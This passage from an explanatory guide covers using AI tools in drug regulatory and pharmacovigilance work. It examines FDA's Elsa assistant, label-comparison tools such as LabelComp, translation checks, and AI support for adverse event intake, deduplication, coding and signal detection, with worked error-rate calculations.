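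The organisation considers the tool a promising research assistant but collected no formal metrics. Users checked the outputs and told the developers about mistakes, and the organisation reports that accuracy improved as it moved to newer models. This is evidence that staff find the tool useful, but it doesn't show how often the summaries are wrong. The organisation plans to collect users' quality assessments systematically, and hopes to extend the tool to literature for signal detection and to periodic safety reports. It built the tool before the CIOMS report came out, and the report cautions that the case may not follow all its recommendations.

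The user remains accountable for reviewing and verifying the content. She can compare the summary with the passages the tool retrieved, but she can't read hundreds of thousands of documents to find a study report it missed. The tool also keeps safety staff from seeing unblinded trial data, which reveal who received the drug, so a colleague with different access rights could ask the same question and get a different summary.

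The claim-by-claim procedure needs two changes because the tool chooses the sources. First, the tool should list every document it retrieved, and the reviewer should approve that list before reading the summary. Second, the team needs to test retrieval separately. Old signal assessments are useful for this because staff gathered their documents by hand. The team can put the same questions to the tool, limit it to documents that predate each assessment, and count how many of the original documents it finds.

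### Elsa, FDA's internal assistant

FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Its suggested uses included summarising adverse events and comparing labels (Food Processing, *FDA Names its Self-Developed AI Tool Elsa*, 2025). Some employees found it accurate, while others got wrong answers (Al-Faruque, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, 2025). Later that month, officials told an industry meeting that they had taken steps to ensure Elsa would not hallucinate (Regulatory Focus, *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*, 2025).

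On 23 July 2025, CNN published a report based on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three said it had cited studies that don't exist or misrepresented real ones. Discoveries in Health Policy's *News items* (2025) quotes one employee telling CNN that if Elsa reduced 20 pages of research to a paragraph, nobody could know whether it had misrepresented or missed something important. To check the summary, a reviewer would have to go back to the 20 pages.

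Commissioner Marty Makary told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, said CNN had "mischaracterized" the agency's information and taken it out of context. It also said some of the sources were disgruntled former employees or had never used the current version. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reported the department's reply and noted that it did not address Elsa's potential to give incorrect or incomplete answers. But FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, had acknowledged the problem to CNN, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

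Both sides accept that Elsa could invent references. The press reports don't show how often it did, or whether an invented study ever affected a decision about a drug.

In 2025, Elsa couldn't open many of the documents that reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried a version of CNN's report. In May 2026, FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so staff no longer have to upload files to each chat. The new version can also generate documents, search the web and read scanned pages. FDA said that its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and use of the outputs, but the announcement included no error rate.

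According to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), officials at the conference that month described retrieval that lets staff trace an output to its data, and an automated framework called REN Bench that checks LLM outputs against FDA's own datasets. They also acknowledged that answers can vary from one query to the next. Steven Musser, a senior official in the food programme, said that a tool might report 100 papers that find a substance dangerous and three that don't, without assessing the quality of any of them. Every claim in such a summary could pass a check against its source, but the reader would still need to know whether the three were the only well-designed studies.

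Several of the people behind Elsa, including Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, had left by July 2026, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). By November it had set up two councils to oversee its use of AI, which it described as "assistive" (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program*). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI, so it helps to search the FDA's site for its policies under both terms.

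FDA staff may therefore read an AI summary of a company's safety submission before, or instead of, some of the full text. Skadden suggests that companies run submissions through AI before filing. A labelling team could do this with a tool cleared for confidential data, then check the output for its required items. If the renal dose limit is missing because it was in a footnote, the team can move it into the main sentence. The team's tool and Elsa may make different errors, so this is only a rough guide to what Elsa would do.

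FDA officials at the conference acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material. If a letter cites a study or quotes a label, someone on the team should also check the source before the company replies.

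## Comparing label versions and local labels

A comparison is harder to check than a summary, which a reviewer can check against its sources with a list of required items. A comparison is harder because it covers two documents and its worst errors are the differences it leaves out. Labelling teams compare successive versions of one label to see what changed, and they compare the core data sheet with each local label to find discrepancies. Comparing versions is easier because most sentences in the two documents are identical.

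### The four steps of a comparison

A tool that compares two versions of a label has to do four things:

1. Extract the text from both files.
2. Match each section in one document to the same section in the other.
3. Find the differences in wording.
4. Decide which differences change the meaning.

An error in one step carries over into the later ones, so the team should be able to inspect the result of each.

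Software that extracts text from a label can read it in the wrong order. On the first pages of a US label, the Highlights run in two columns, and a two-column table of contents may start lower on the same page. Software that reads the whole left column before the right one mixes the Highlights with the table of contents. Footers cause a smaller problem, because one added paragraph can shift every page number and produce dozens of trivial differences. *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp* (Neyarapally, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison tool, built by an FDA team, that strips out standard footers but keeps unusual ones. The last item on a page is sometimes a number from a table, so keeping unusual footers avoids deleting a frequency from the label, though it leaves some clutter for the reviewer.

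Matching the sections first greatly reduces the work. If each version has 200 sentences and the tool knows which ones correspond, it needs about 200 comparisons. If a sentence could be anywhere in the other document, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible pairs. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026, *No More Free Lunch*) trained a small language model on 22 tasks and lengthened the text from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text, such as finding what is missing from a copy that keeps the original order, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. On tasks where the work grows faster, such as the same search with the passages in random order, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

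If the company moves a reaction from Warnings and Precautions to Adverse Reactions, a tool that matches labels by section reports a deletion in one section and an addition in the other. The reviewer has to recognise this as a move and then ask whether the company meant to make the warning less prominent.

Ordinary comparison software, which programmers call a diff, is enough for the third step. It finds the stretches of text that two versions share and reports everything else. It gives the same answer every time and misses no change in the text it receives. But when a paragraph contains many changes, a diff may mark the whole paragraph, so LabelComp splits each subsection into sentences before comparing them.

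The fourth step is the difficult one, because the size of a change in wording has little to do with its importance. These invented edits are based on the joint-pain tablet's warnings:

| Old version | New version | Change in wording | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure liver enzymes every 4 weeks | Measure liver enzymes every 4 months | One word | Patients have far fewer tests |
| Do not give the tablets to patients with active liver disease | The tablets are contraindicated in patients with active liver disease | Half the sentence | None |
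| Serious stomach bleeding occurred in 2 in 1,000 patients | Serious stomach bleeding is uncommon | Most of the sentence | Less precise but consistent: in an EU label, "uncommon" means from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| Serious stomach bleeding is uncommon | Serious stomach bleeding is rare | One word | The stated frequency falls below 1 in 1,000 |

A diff treats all four alike. *HoH* (2025), a study of outdated information in retrieval systems, includes a test of methods for finding factual changes between versions of Wikipedia pages. A character-by-character diff reached an accuracy of 20.85% and an F1 score of 34.5%. A method that flags every pair of sentences would get exactly these scores if 20.85% of the pairs contained a real change. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.2085, so

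F1 = 2 × 0.2085 × 1 / (0.2085 + 1) = 0.345

A language model trained for the task did better, and did best when its input marked which words differed. This suggests using a diff to find the changes and the model to help sort them.

### How LabelComp finds new adverse events

Roughly, LabelComp uses ordinary software to compare the text of label versions, then searches the changed text for adverse events. It reads five sections of a US label: Boxed Warning, Contraindications, Warnings and Precautions, Adverse Reactions, and Drug Interactions.

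LabelComp recognises adverse events by two methods. The first is RxBERT, a language model that FDA scientists trained on prescription labels. Like other BERT models, it marks words in a text instead of writing new text, so it can't add an event that appears in neither label. The second method searches the labels for the most specific terms in MedDRA. LabelComp accepts a term if either method finds it, so it misses fewer events but lets in false alarms. For example, the MedDRA search ignores capital letters, so the word "all" can match ALL, the abbreviation for acute lymphocytic leukaemia.

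The tool then checks whether the term was already in the same main section of the old label. If not, it marks the term as new.

To validate LabelComp, reviewers ran it on 87 pairs of label PDFs for drugs that FDA approved in 2021 and 2022. (The paper counts only 52 updated labels for these drugs and doesn't explain how they made 87 pairs.) The reviewers sorted the results into six categories:

| Result | Count | Example |
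|---|---|---|
| New adverse event, correctly found | 305 | "Chest discomfort" |
| Event already in the old label | 27 | Four existing terms run together as one |
| Incomplete or inaccurate term | 75 | "Pressure", reported as well as "blood pressure" |
| Not an adverse event | 54 | "Cancer", in a description of trial patients |
| New adverse event missed | 1 | A term in a table footnote |
| Pair of labels with no new event | 21 | |

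The published precision depends on whether old events and partial terms count as correct. It is 0.881 if both do, 0.720 if only old events do, and 0.661 if neither does. The strictest figure is the best guide to a labelling team's workload, because it means about a third of the highlighted terms are not new adverse events. Partial terms are less of a nuisance than the other false positives, because they still lead the reviewer to the right sentence.

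### One miss in 306

The paper's abstract reports one missed event out of 483 detected. That total is the sum of the whole table, including 21 pairs of labels with no new event and 156 results that were wrong, partial or not new. Recall depends only on the true items, of which 305 were found and one was missed, so recall was 305/306, or 0.997, and the observed miss rate was 0.33%.

For one miss, the formula 4.7/n gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the real miss rate, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The more common two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, has an upper limit of about 1.8%, which is the more cautious figure for planning.

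If a company used the tool on label updates containing a total of 1,000 new adverse events, the tool would miss about 3 at the observed rate and 18 at the upper bound. A reviewer who checked only the highlighted terms would have about 1,500 to check (997/0.661) and would find none of the missed events.

LabelComp's display lets a reviewer find some of the adverse events that the software misses. It shows all new wording in blue and adds yellow highlighting to the terms it recognises as adverse events, so a reviewer who reads the blue text can spot a term without a highlight. The paper's example of a missed event is "abscess", which a reviewer found by going through the differences in the text. This works only if the extraction step captured the text. If the software drops a footnote from both files, the footnote never appears in blue.

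There are reasons to think the real recall is lower than 0.997. The reviewers could see the tool's results while they looked for missed events, and reading the original PDFs separately was optional. They did consult FDA's database of safety labelling changes, but nobody made a complete list of the changes before seeing the tool's output. The 306 events are also clustered, since a single update can add a dozen, so they are weaker evidence than 306 events from different labels. One author also checked labels of 53 drugs approved in 2020 and found no misses, but the paper gives no counts for this check.

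All these drugs were also new, with labels in the current US format. Extracting information from older labels, or labels from other countries, could be much harder.

Even with perfect recall, the tool would cover only part of a label update. It doesn't read Dosage and Administration or Use in Specific Populations, so a new dose limit for patients with kidney disease wouldn't appear. Stricter advice on liver tests contains no new adverse event, so it would show as changed text without a highlight. The tool also wouldn't mark "hepatic necrosis" as new if the old Adverse Reactions section had mentioned it in a sentence about other medicines in the same class. For US brand-name drugs, a team can check its list of changes against FDA's *Drug Safety Labeling Changes SLC Database*, which also covers Use in Specific Populations and the patient documents.

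### LLMs compared with plain text comparison

LabelComp predates the widespread use of LLMs for this work. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of an LLM on pairs of label versions, though several studies come close.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, reached an average F1 of 71%, and no model got above 40% on the code. Three models that were asked to find inserted lines instead scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. An LLM that compares labels may therefore report a new warning reliably and overlook a deleted one.

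The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for label work, where an update may remove one sentence from 40 pages. A diff would have easily found the deleted lines in the poems and the code, because all the other lines were the same in both versions. Fu and colleagues found that scores rose by about 36% on average when they put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. A diff can supply these markers in a real comparison.

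Newer models have probably improved, but unevenly. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated the test with a different model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available. The replacement model found most of the missing lines, but on the code it also listed many lines that weren't missing, and its score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

The closest study of real labels is *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026). To find when each adverse event first entered a drug's EU label, the summary of product characteristics, the team collected 17,763 label versions covering 1,513 medicines. They had the LLM DeepSeek V3 list the adverse events in section 4.8 of each version. Two researchers checked the lists for the latest versions by hand and found them 95.1% accurate. Missing events were the most common error.

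The researchers' aim was to date the events, and 95.1% is good for that. For comparing two versions, separate lists create a new kind of error. If the model overlooks hepatic necrosis in version 4 and finds it in version 5, the event looks new when it was there all along. The median medicine in the dataset had 48 adverse events. Suppose a model missed 3% of them in each version, independently. The expected number of false differences would be

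48 × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 2.8

per comparison. A model often repeats its mistakes on identical text, so the real number would probably be lower. A diff avoids the problem, because a sentence that is the same in both versions never reaches the list of changes. Kefala and colleagues themselves recommend looking at combinations of LLMs with rule-based methods.

For two versions in the same language, a diff should produce the list of changes, and an LLM may annotate it. The LLM can group the changes by topic, briefly explain what each one does, and put those that look clinically important at the top. It shouldn't remove any changes from the list, but it can put those it classifies as trivial at the bottom, where a person can still see them.

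Asking a second LLM to check the list for gaps is a weak safeguard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models judging clinical notes were good at confirming what was there but poor at noticing omissions. It also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### The core data sheet against 60 local labels

A diff is almost useless for comparing a core data sheet with local labels, because the two documents share few whole sentences. Their structures also differ. A US label lists contraindications in section 4 and adverse reactions in section 6, while the EU document has them in sections 4.3 and 4.8. The amount of detail varies too. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* counted the words of safety information on labels for 33 cancer and supportive medicines. The labels averaged 8,903 words in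 China, 5,304 in the US and 4,829 in Japan. For 18 of the 33 medicines, the researchers had no label from the same manufacturer in the other countries and used a reference product instead, so some of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than countries.

The team can start from the list of required safety statements in the core data sheet, the same list it uses to check summaries. For each statement, the tool searches the local label, returns the closest passage, and marks the statement as "same meaning", "different meaning", or "absent". It then lists safety statements in the local label that the core data sheet lacks, such as a warning that one regulator demanded.

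An LLM has an advantage here over methods that compare words. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 pairs of statements from FDA and EMA guidance on clinical development, each labelled as agreeing, diverging, or having one agency silent on the point. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, averaged an F1 of 0.83 across the three labels, against 0.51 for a method based on shared words and a few rules. On the silent pairs, which resemble a missing warning, the scores were 0.78 and 0.33. The word-based method failed where two statements used the same vocabulary for different requirements. For example, in trials of a bowel disease, one agency asked for a "modified Mayo score of 5–9" and the other for a "full Mayo score of 9–12".

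The test is small, with only 21 silent pairs, and includes no labelling documents. The two people who annotated it work on software products and have no formal regulatory qualification. The test differs most from a company's task in that people had matched the statements beforehand, whereas a label tool has to find the matching passage itself. When that search fails, the tool will report a warning as absent although it is there, or match it to the wrong passage and report it as present.

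### Finding the cause of a difference

When the tool finds a difference, the company needs to know whether it is a regulator's requirement, a pending submission or a mistake. The answer is in the regulatory file, not in the two texts being compared. The labelling specialist can usually find it by checking the text the company last submitted in that country and the text the regulator approved.

- The published label differs from the approved text. Somebody introduced an error after approval, for example in typesetting.
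- The approved text differs from the submitted text. The regulator asked for a change, and its letter should give the reason.
- A submission with the new wording is still open. The difference is pending.
- No submission contains the new wording. Either someone decided not to file it, and there should be a record of the decision, or the company forgot.

Researchers who have only the public labels can't take these steps. *Investigating Variations in Medicine Approvals for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a comparison of labels in five countries, found that some labels lacked dosage information, but a label alone can't show whether the regulator intended the omission. Some differences have an obvious legal cause. Most countries in southern Africa have their own legislated rules for the outer packaging of medicines, according to *Outer packaging labelling of medicines in Southern African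 Development Community (SADC) countries*.

The results for the joint-pain tablet might look like this. The details are invented, and in practice each source entry would be a full link with the date and exact passage.

| Finding | Source in the local label | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: no warning about hepatic necrosis | Version 6, section 5 | Pending; the company filed the change in October | No new filing; check progress every month |
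| Japan: liver tests every 2 weeks for the first 2 months, where the core data sheet has every 4 weeks | Version 9, section 8 | Regulator's requirement, stated in its approval letter | Keep; a safety physician considers stricter testing for all countries |
| Mexico: no contraindication in active liver disease | Version 4, Contraindications | Mistake; the submission left it out | File a correction now and review liver cases from Mexico |
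| Germany: leaflet has "erhöhte Leberwerte" (raised liver values) for severe liver injury | Version 11, section 4 | Mistake in translation | Correct it and check other leaflets from the same translator |
| Australia: no 100 mg limit in renal impairment | Version 7, section 4.2 | Tool error; the limit is in a footnote | Close, and report the lost footnote to the engineers |

The specialist fills in the cause and the decision. An LLM with access to the regulatory file could suggest a cause, but it should link to the letter or submission it relied on. Without that evidence, any unexplained difference could easily be attributed to a "regulator's requirement" and closed without further investigation.

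"Pending" can also hide a stalled submission. One that has been open for 14 months may have stalled because nobody answered the regulator's question, but each monthly comparison will list the same cause. Recording the filing date makes the delay visible. A local label can also differ for two reasons at once. For example, Japan's regulator may have set the two-week interval years ago, while the new warning about hepatic necrosis is still under review. The team should therefore record a cause for each statement rather than one for the whole country.

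### Translations

Within the EU, a company may need the same approved text in 24 languages, and a diff can't compare one language with another. Research on real documents suggests that LLMs have struggled with this too. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) covers 224 Swiss government web pages in English, German, French and Italian, whose versions differed unintentionally. One English page, for instance, lacked a whole paragraph on emergency calls that was in the German version. Students marked the words whose meaning differed, and the researchers measured how closely each model's marks matched the students', with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

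GPT-4o scored between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the language. Two students who marked the same pages agreed with each other at 0.44 to 0.65, so the task is hard for people too. The best simple method, which compares numerical representations of the words, scored 0.12 to 0.26. The LLMs marked too few differences, especially towards the end of a document.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the prompt required it to score every word, which is awkward for an LLM and more than a labelling team needs. Current models working on one section at a time should do better. The more important result for testing is that GPT-4o scored 0.41 to 0.43 on artificial documents, which two of the same researchers had designed for an earlier study by joining sentences. A company that tests its tool only on labels with planted errors could get a similarly flattering result.

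Software can check some things across languages without understanding either text. Numbers should match once the software accounts for local conventions: "0,5 mg" in a German label is 0.5 mg, and "1.000 Patienten" is 1,000 patients. Medical terms can also be compared, because a MedDRA term has the same code in every language. If the English text contains the code for hepatic necrosis and the German text doesn't, someone should look. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) describes a similar check for an LLM that translates Japanese safety reports into English at the drug company GSK. It compares the drug names and adverse events in the original and the translation, and flags those without a match. Comparing medical terms works less well on patient leaflets, which use everyday words.

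Neither check covers how strongly an instruction is worded. German contraindications normally use "darf nicht" (must not), while "sollte nicht" (should not) reads as advice. A reviewer who doesn't know German may ask for a translation back into English, but the LLM may turn the weak German sentence into the standard English one, which would hide the error. For statements on the must-include list, the company needs a reader who is fluent in the language and knows the medical terms.

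### Instructions for medical devices

Device instructions lack several of the features that make drug labels easier to compare. LabelComp finds drug label sections by their standard titles and numbers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists what instructions for use must contain but doesn't fix the order, and each member state decides which languages it requires. One booklet may cover several models in a dozen languages, so a comparison tool first has to identify which pages belong together.

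Much of a label's meaning also lies outside its sentences, for example in their order. Suppose the instructions for an infusion pump contain the steps "Close the clamp" and "Remove the tubing from the pump". If a new version reverses them, the words are the same, but a user who follows it could let the drug run freely into the patient. A comparison that ignores moved text, as many do to reduce clutter, would report no change. Comparisons of step-by-step instructions therefore need a setting that reports any change in order.

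Pictures and symbols cause a similar problem. An arrow in a diagram may point the wrong way after a redesign. Manufacturers may also replace a phrase such as "do not reuse" with an international symbol, in this case a crossed-out figure 2. Software that extracts only text will report a missing warning when a symbol replaces the phrase, and will report nothing when the symbol disappears. Software that compares page images will pick up both changes. Someone who knows the device then has to judge what the changes mean, preferably by following the new instructions on the device itself.

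The team also has to decide which version is current. Pumps in hospitals may run different software releases, each with its own instructions, so the team has to match documents by model and software release as well as country. A warning missing from one country's booklet may concern a model the company doesn't sell there.

The decision column in the table of findings also changes. In the US, many devices reach the market through a clearance called a 510(k). A company needs a new clearance before selling a changed version of such a device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Rewording the instructions can require a new clearance, for example if the new text extends the pump's use from hospitals to patients' homes. An LLM can detect that "in hospital" has disappeared from the first page, but a regulatory specialist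 has to decide whether the company may ship the booklet.

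## Using AI on adverse event reports and safety signals

Unlike label changes, which happen a few times a year, safety reports arrive every day, and many have a legal deadline. Niklas Norén, head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, says in the centre's podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1* that interest in AI for drug safety has shifted towards handling these reports because the work is expensive and often boring. The centre works with the World Health Organization and searches a global database of 42 million adverse event reports.

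The company that sells the joint-pain tablet processes the Ohio report of hepatic necrosis in seven steps, and AI tools exist for all of them.

### Taking in the report

The pharmacist's phone call of 2 March becomes a written note. Other reports arrive as emails, scanned forms or journal articles. A tool can pick out the facts and fill in the fields of the safety database, and a person then compares the fields with the source.

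CIOMS describes a drug company's trial of GPT-4 for extracting data from adverse event reports. Four experienced staff processed a set of cases, either by hand or with the fields already filled in by GPT-4. The company estimated that pre-filling the fields saved 39% of processing time, or about 20 minutes per case. On average, staff corrected 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in a case.

The comparison included only four people, so the time saved is a rough estimate. The 2.4 corrections include only errors that somebody noticed. The share of fields that matched the correct entry also varied by source, from 85% to 100% for clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, in which companies help patients use their medicines.

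Errors in some fields matter far more than errors in others. If a hospital sends a follow-up letter on 12 March and the tool enters that as the date of first receipt, the database will show a reporting deadline of 27 March, ten days after the real one. A reviewer should therefore always check the receipt date, the seriousness and the drug name against the source, even if she only samples the other fields.

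The most serious miss happens when a tool sorts incoming messages, before anyone fills in the case fields. A customer who emails to ask for a refund might mention that the tablets put her mother in hospital. If the tool files the email under refunds, no case enters the database and no one sees a reporting deadline. Someone has to read a regular sample of the messages that the tool did not flag as possible adverse event reports.

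Companies also search medical journals for case reports. CIOMS lists the EU's adverse reaction database and Lareb, the Dutch drug safety centre, among those already using AI for this. Suppose a search on the tablet's ingredient returns 500 articles a month, five of which describe a case the company must report. A tool with a recall of 0.95 could discard 400 of them and save most of the reading. It would also miss a reportable case about every four months (5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a month), and the company's report would probably be late by the time anyone found the case.

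### Checking for duplicates

The patient's husband might report the same case on the company's website, and the hospital might report it to FDA. The tablet will look more dangerous than it is if the company counts one patient three times, and safer than it is if the company merges two patients into one.

Finding duplicate reports in a large database is hard because very few of the possible pairs are true duplicates. A million reports make about 500 billion possible pairs. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports have a single duplicate, 50,000 of those pairs are true duplicates, or one in 10 million. A tool that wrongly matched only one in a million unrelated pairs would produce 500,000 false matches, or ten for every true duplicate pair.

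CIOMS describes how one regulator handles duplicate reports in a database of more than 28 million reports. The software first discards pairs of reports that have too little in common. It scores the remaining pairs for similarity, using both the coded data and the free text, and joins high-scoring pairs into groups. It then picks the most representative report in each group and leaves the others out of statistical searches.

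In an early test, the duplicate-detection software found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological products, with almost no false matches. Later versions reached F1 scores above 0.9 on some sets of drug reports and beat the regulator's existing methods. The software now processes about 8,000 new reports a day, too many for people to confirm each result. At the time of the CIOMS report, the regulator had no solid plan for checking that performance stayed high, and nobody had studied how removing duplicates affected signal detection.

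Norén points out that the two errors a duplicate-detection tool can make have very different consequences. If the tool misses a duplicate, staff waste some time on a case series that is smaller than it looks. If it removes an important report by mistake, the company could detect a signal late or never. He has also seen a simple tool flag nearly every true duplicate along with a large number of false ones. The reviewers became desensitized and overlooked real duplicates, so the tool and its users together performed worse than the tool's recall suggested.

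A drug company has far fewer reports than a regulator, so its tool can link suspected duplicates and leave a person to decide whether to merge them. For example, two reports of hepatic necrosis in a 54-year-old woman in the same month may describe one patient or two, and a call to the hospital usually shows which.

### Coding the event

"Hepatic necrosis" is a MedDRA term, so the pharmacist's report is easy to code. The husband's report is harder to code if he wrote "her liver is dying" or also mentioned blood tests. A tool suggests a term, and a trained coder accepts or changes it.

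If the tool suggests a term for raised liver enzymes based on the blood tests, and the coder accepts it, the event will match the US label. The case then loses its 15-day deadline, even if everyone does the later steps correctly. The physician who judges the case should therefore see the reporter's words beside the code.

Drug names also need codes. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has a tool for this called Koda, which Norén says can pass difficult names to a person. This helps only when Koda recognises that a name is difficult.

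### Writing the narrative

Each case has a narrative, a short account of what happened to the patient. Some tools fill a template from the coded fields. A template can't invent a fact, but it leaves out anything that nobody coded, such as the pharmacist's remark that the patient had stopped drinking alcohol years earlier. An LLM that reads the original note can include the remark but may change its meaning. The reviewer needs the note as well as the fields, and can check the narrative claim by claim, as with a label summary.

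The GSK tool that translates Japanese safety reports, described in the section on label versions, has checks for some of these errors. Hakim and colleagues published them in 2025 as a proof of concept for "guardrails", software limits on what an LLM takes in or puts out:

- A check on incoming documents holds back any that don't look like safety reports.
- The comparison of drug names and adverse events catches an invented drug or a changed event.
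- An uncertainty measure marks the parts of the text where the model's word choices were least certain.

Comparing names is the most dependable of the three checks, because an invented drug name has no match in the source. It misses a translation that names the right two drugs but swaps the suspected one with the one the patient took for a headache. It also misses a change from "no history of hepatitis" to "history of hepatitis", since "hepatitis" appears in both texts. The uncertainty marks show a reviewer where to look first, but the unmarked text still needs reading. A company that copies these checks would have to plant known errors in its own reports and count how many get through.

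### Judging whether the event is expected

The physician next compares the event with the US label that was in force. Reading the label for every case is slow, so some teams use a ready-made list of the adverse events on each label.

Painter, Powell and Bate (2025) describe PVLens, a tool that builds such lists for US labels. All three work at the drug company GSK, which paid for the study. PVLens searches each label for words in medical dictionaries, converts them to MedDRA terms and adds dates from FDA's records of safety labelling changes, all without an LLM. It can process more than 50,000 labels in under an hour, and experts review the results on a web page.

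The published test covers 97 labels. Twelve reviewers, most of them pharmacy students, checked the extracted terms. Two reviewers worked on each label separately, and an experienced drug safety scientist settled their disagreements.

| Part of the label | Correct terms | Wrong terms | Missed terms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 4,223 | 887 | 66 | 0.826 | 0.985 |
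| Indications | 170 | 110 | 10 | 0.607 | 0.944 |
| Boxed warnings | 187 | 155 | 3 | 0.547 | 0.984 |
| All | 4,580 | 1,152 | 79 | 0.799 | 0.983 |

The overall F1 score is 0.882. The reported recall may be too high. Reviewers added 1,012 terms that they thought the tool had missed, but Painter and colleagues counted only the 79 that they could convert to MedDRA terms and that passed their other filters. They give specific reasons for excluding 33 of the rest. If all 1,012 were real misses, recall would be 4,580/5,592, or 0.82. Many were probably repeats or phrases with no MedDRA equivalent, so the true recall lies between 0.82 and the reported figure. The reviewers also worked from the tool's list, which made missed terms harder to spot.

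Painter and colleagues accept the lower precision because they consider a missed adverse event riskier than an extra one. That is true for a scientist who wants to know which drugs carry a liver warning. When the list decides whether an event is expected, the risks are reversed:

- If hepatic necrosis is on the label but missing from the list, the case looks unexpected. The company sends FDA a report within 15 days that could have waited.
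- If hepatic necrosis is on the list but not on the label, the case looks expected. It goes into the next periodic report, and the company breaks the law.

About 17% of the adverse events that PVLens listed were wrong (887 of 5,110), or roughly nine per label. Painter and colleagues don't break these down by cause, but a dictionary search can easily produce such errors. It finds "hepatic necrosis" in a sentence about other medicines of the same class, and in "no cases of hepatic necrosis occurred". A correct entry can also mislead a hurried user who assumes that "hepatitis" on the list includes hepatic necrosis.

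The company can use the list safely if staff handle missing and listed events differently. When an event is missing from the list, staff treat the case as unexpected and report it within 15 days, which leads to a few unnecessary early reports. When the event is on the list and the case is serious, a person reads the relevant sentence in the label before anyone extends the deadline. This still saves time because nobody has to search a whole label to confirm that an event is absent.

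### Medical assessment

The safety physician then considers whether the tablet caused the injury. In a study that CIOMS summarises, a drug company trained a Bayesian network to predict this judgement. The network combines the probabilities of linked facts, such as whether the timing fits and whether the event came back when the patient took the drug again. Experienced physicians helped to design the links. The company trained the network on 50,000 cases that its medical experts had already assessed, and tested it on another 20,000.

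The model found 90% of the cases that the experts had linked to the drug. Of the cases where the model predicted a link, the experts had also found one in 78%. The model would therefore miss about 100 of every 1,000 cases that the experts linked to a drug.

CIOMS records a lower risk rating for this model because it covers only solicited cases, which companies collect through organised programmes rather than from people who report on their own initiative. That rating is debatable because a wrong "not related" could remove the duty to report. For a case from a post-marketing study, US rules require a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The Ohio pharmacist phoned unprompted, so the duty to report her case doesn't depend on the company's view of the cause.

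The test measured the model's agreement with one company's experts during a period when their practice was consistent. Physicians often disagree about what caused an adverse event, and CIOMS describes this variation as well documented. The model can suggest an answer and list the facts behind it, but a physician who reads the suggestion before the case can no longer form an independent view.

### Reviewing the signal

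One case rarely proves anything, so safety teams look for patterns across reports. The usual first step is a disproportionality analysis, which asks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for all others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the event with the drug, and b is the number of reports of other events with the drug. The corresponding counts for all other drugs are c and d.

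Suppose that by April the database contains 600 reports for the tablet, three of them of hepatic necrosis, and a million reports for other drugs, 1,000 of them of hepatic necrosis. Hepatic necrosis then accounts for 0.5% of the tablet's reports and 0.1% of the reports for other drugs, a ratio of 5. A common screening rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test, and these figures meet all three criteria. If the duplicate check had wrongly merged two of the three reports, the count would be two and the software would raise no alert.

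Such statistics also produce many false alarms, and some tools try to dismiss them. CIOMS describes a study of galcanezumab, a migraine drug, in which software looked for other medicines that appeared unusually often in the same reports. If the US label of one of those medicines listed the event, the researchers removed the cases and recalculated. This dismissed 13% to 20% of the signals, depending on which of three other migraine drugs served as the comparison. For the signals that remained, it reduced the cases needing manual review by 15% to 26%.

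This software could miss a real risk from the joint-pain tablet. Many people with joint pain also take paracetamol (acetaminophen), which can cause severe liver injury. If seven of the nine patients had taken it, the software would remove their cases and leave two, too few for an alert. But the tablet could still have caused the injuries, and the two drugs might be more dangerous together. A safety physician should read the cases that such a tool removes before the team closes a signal.

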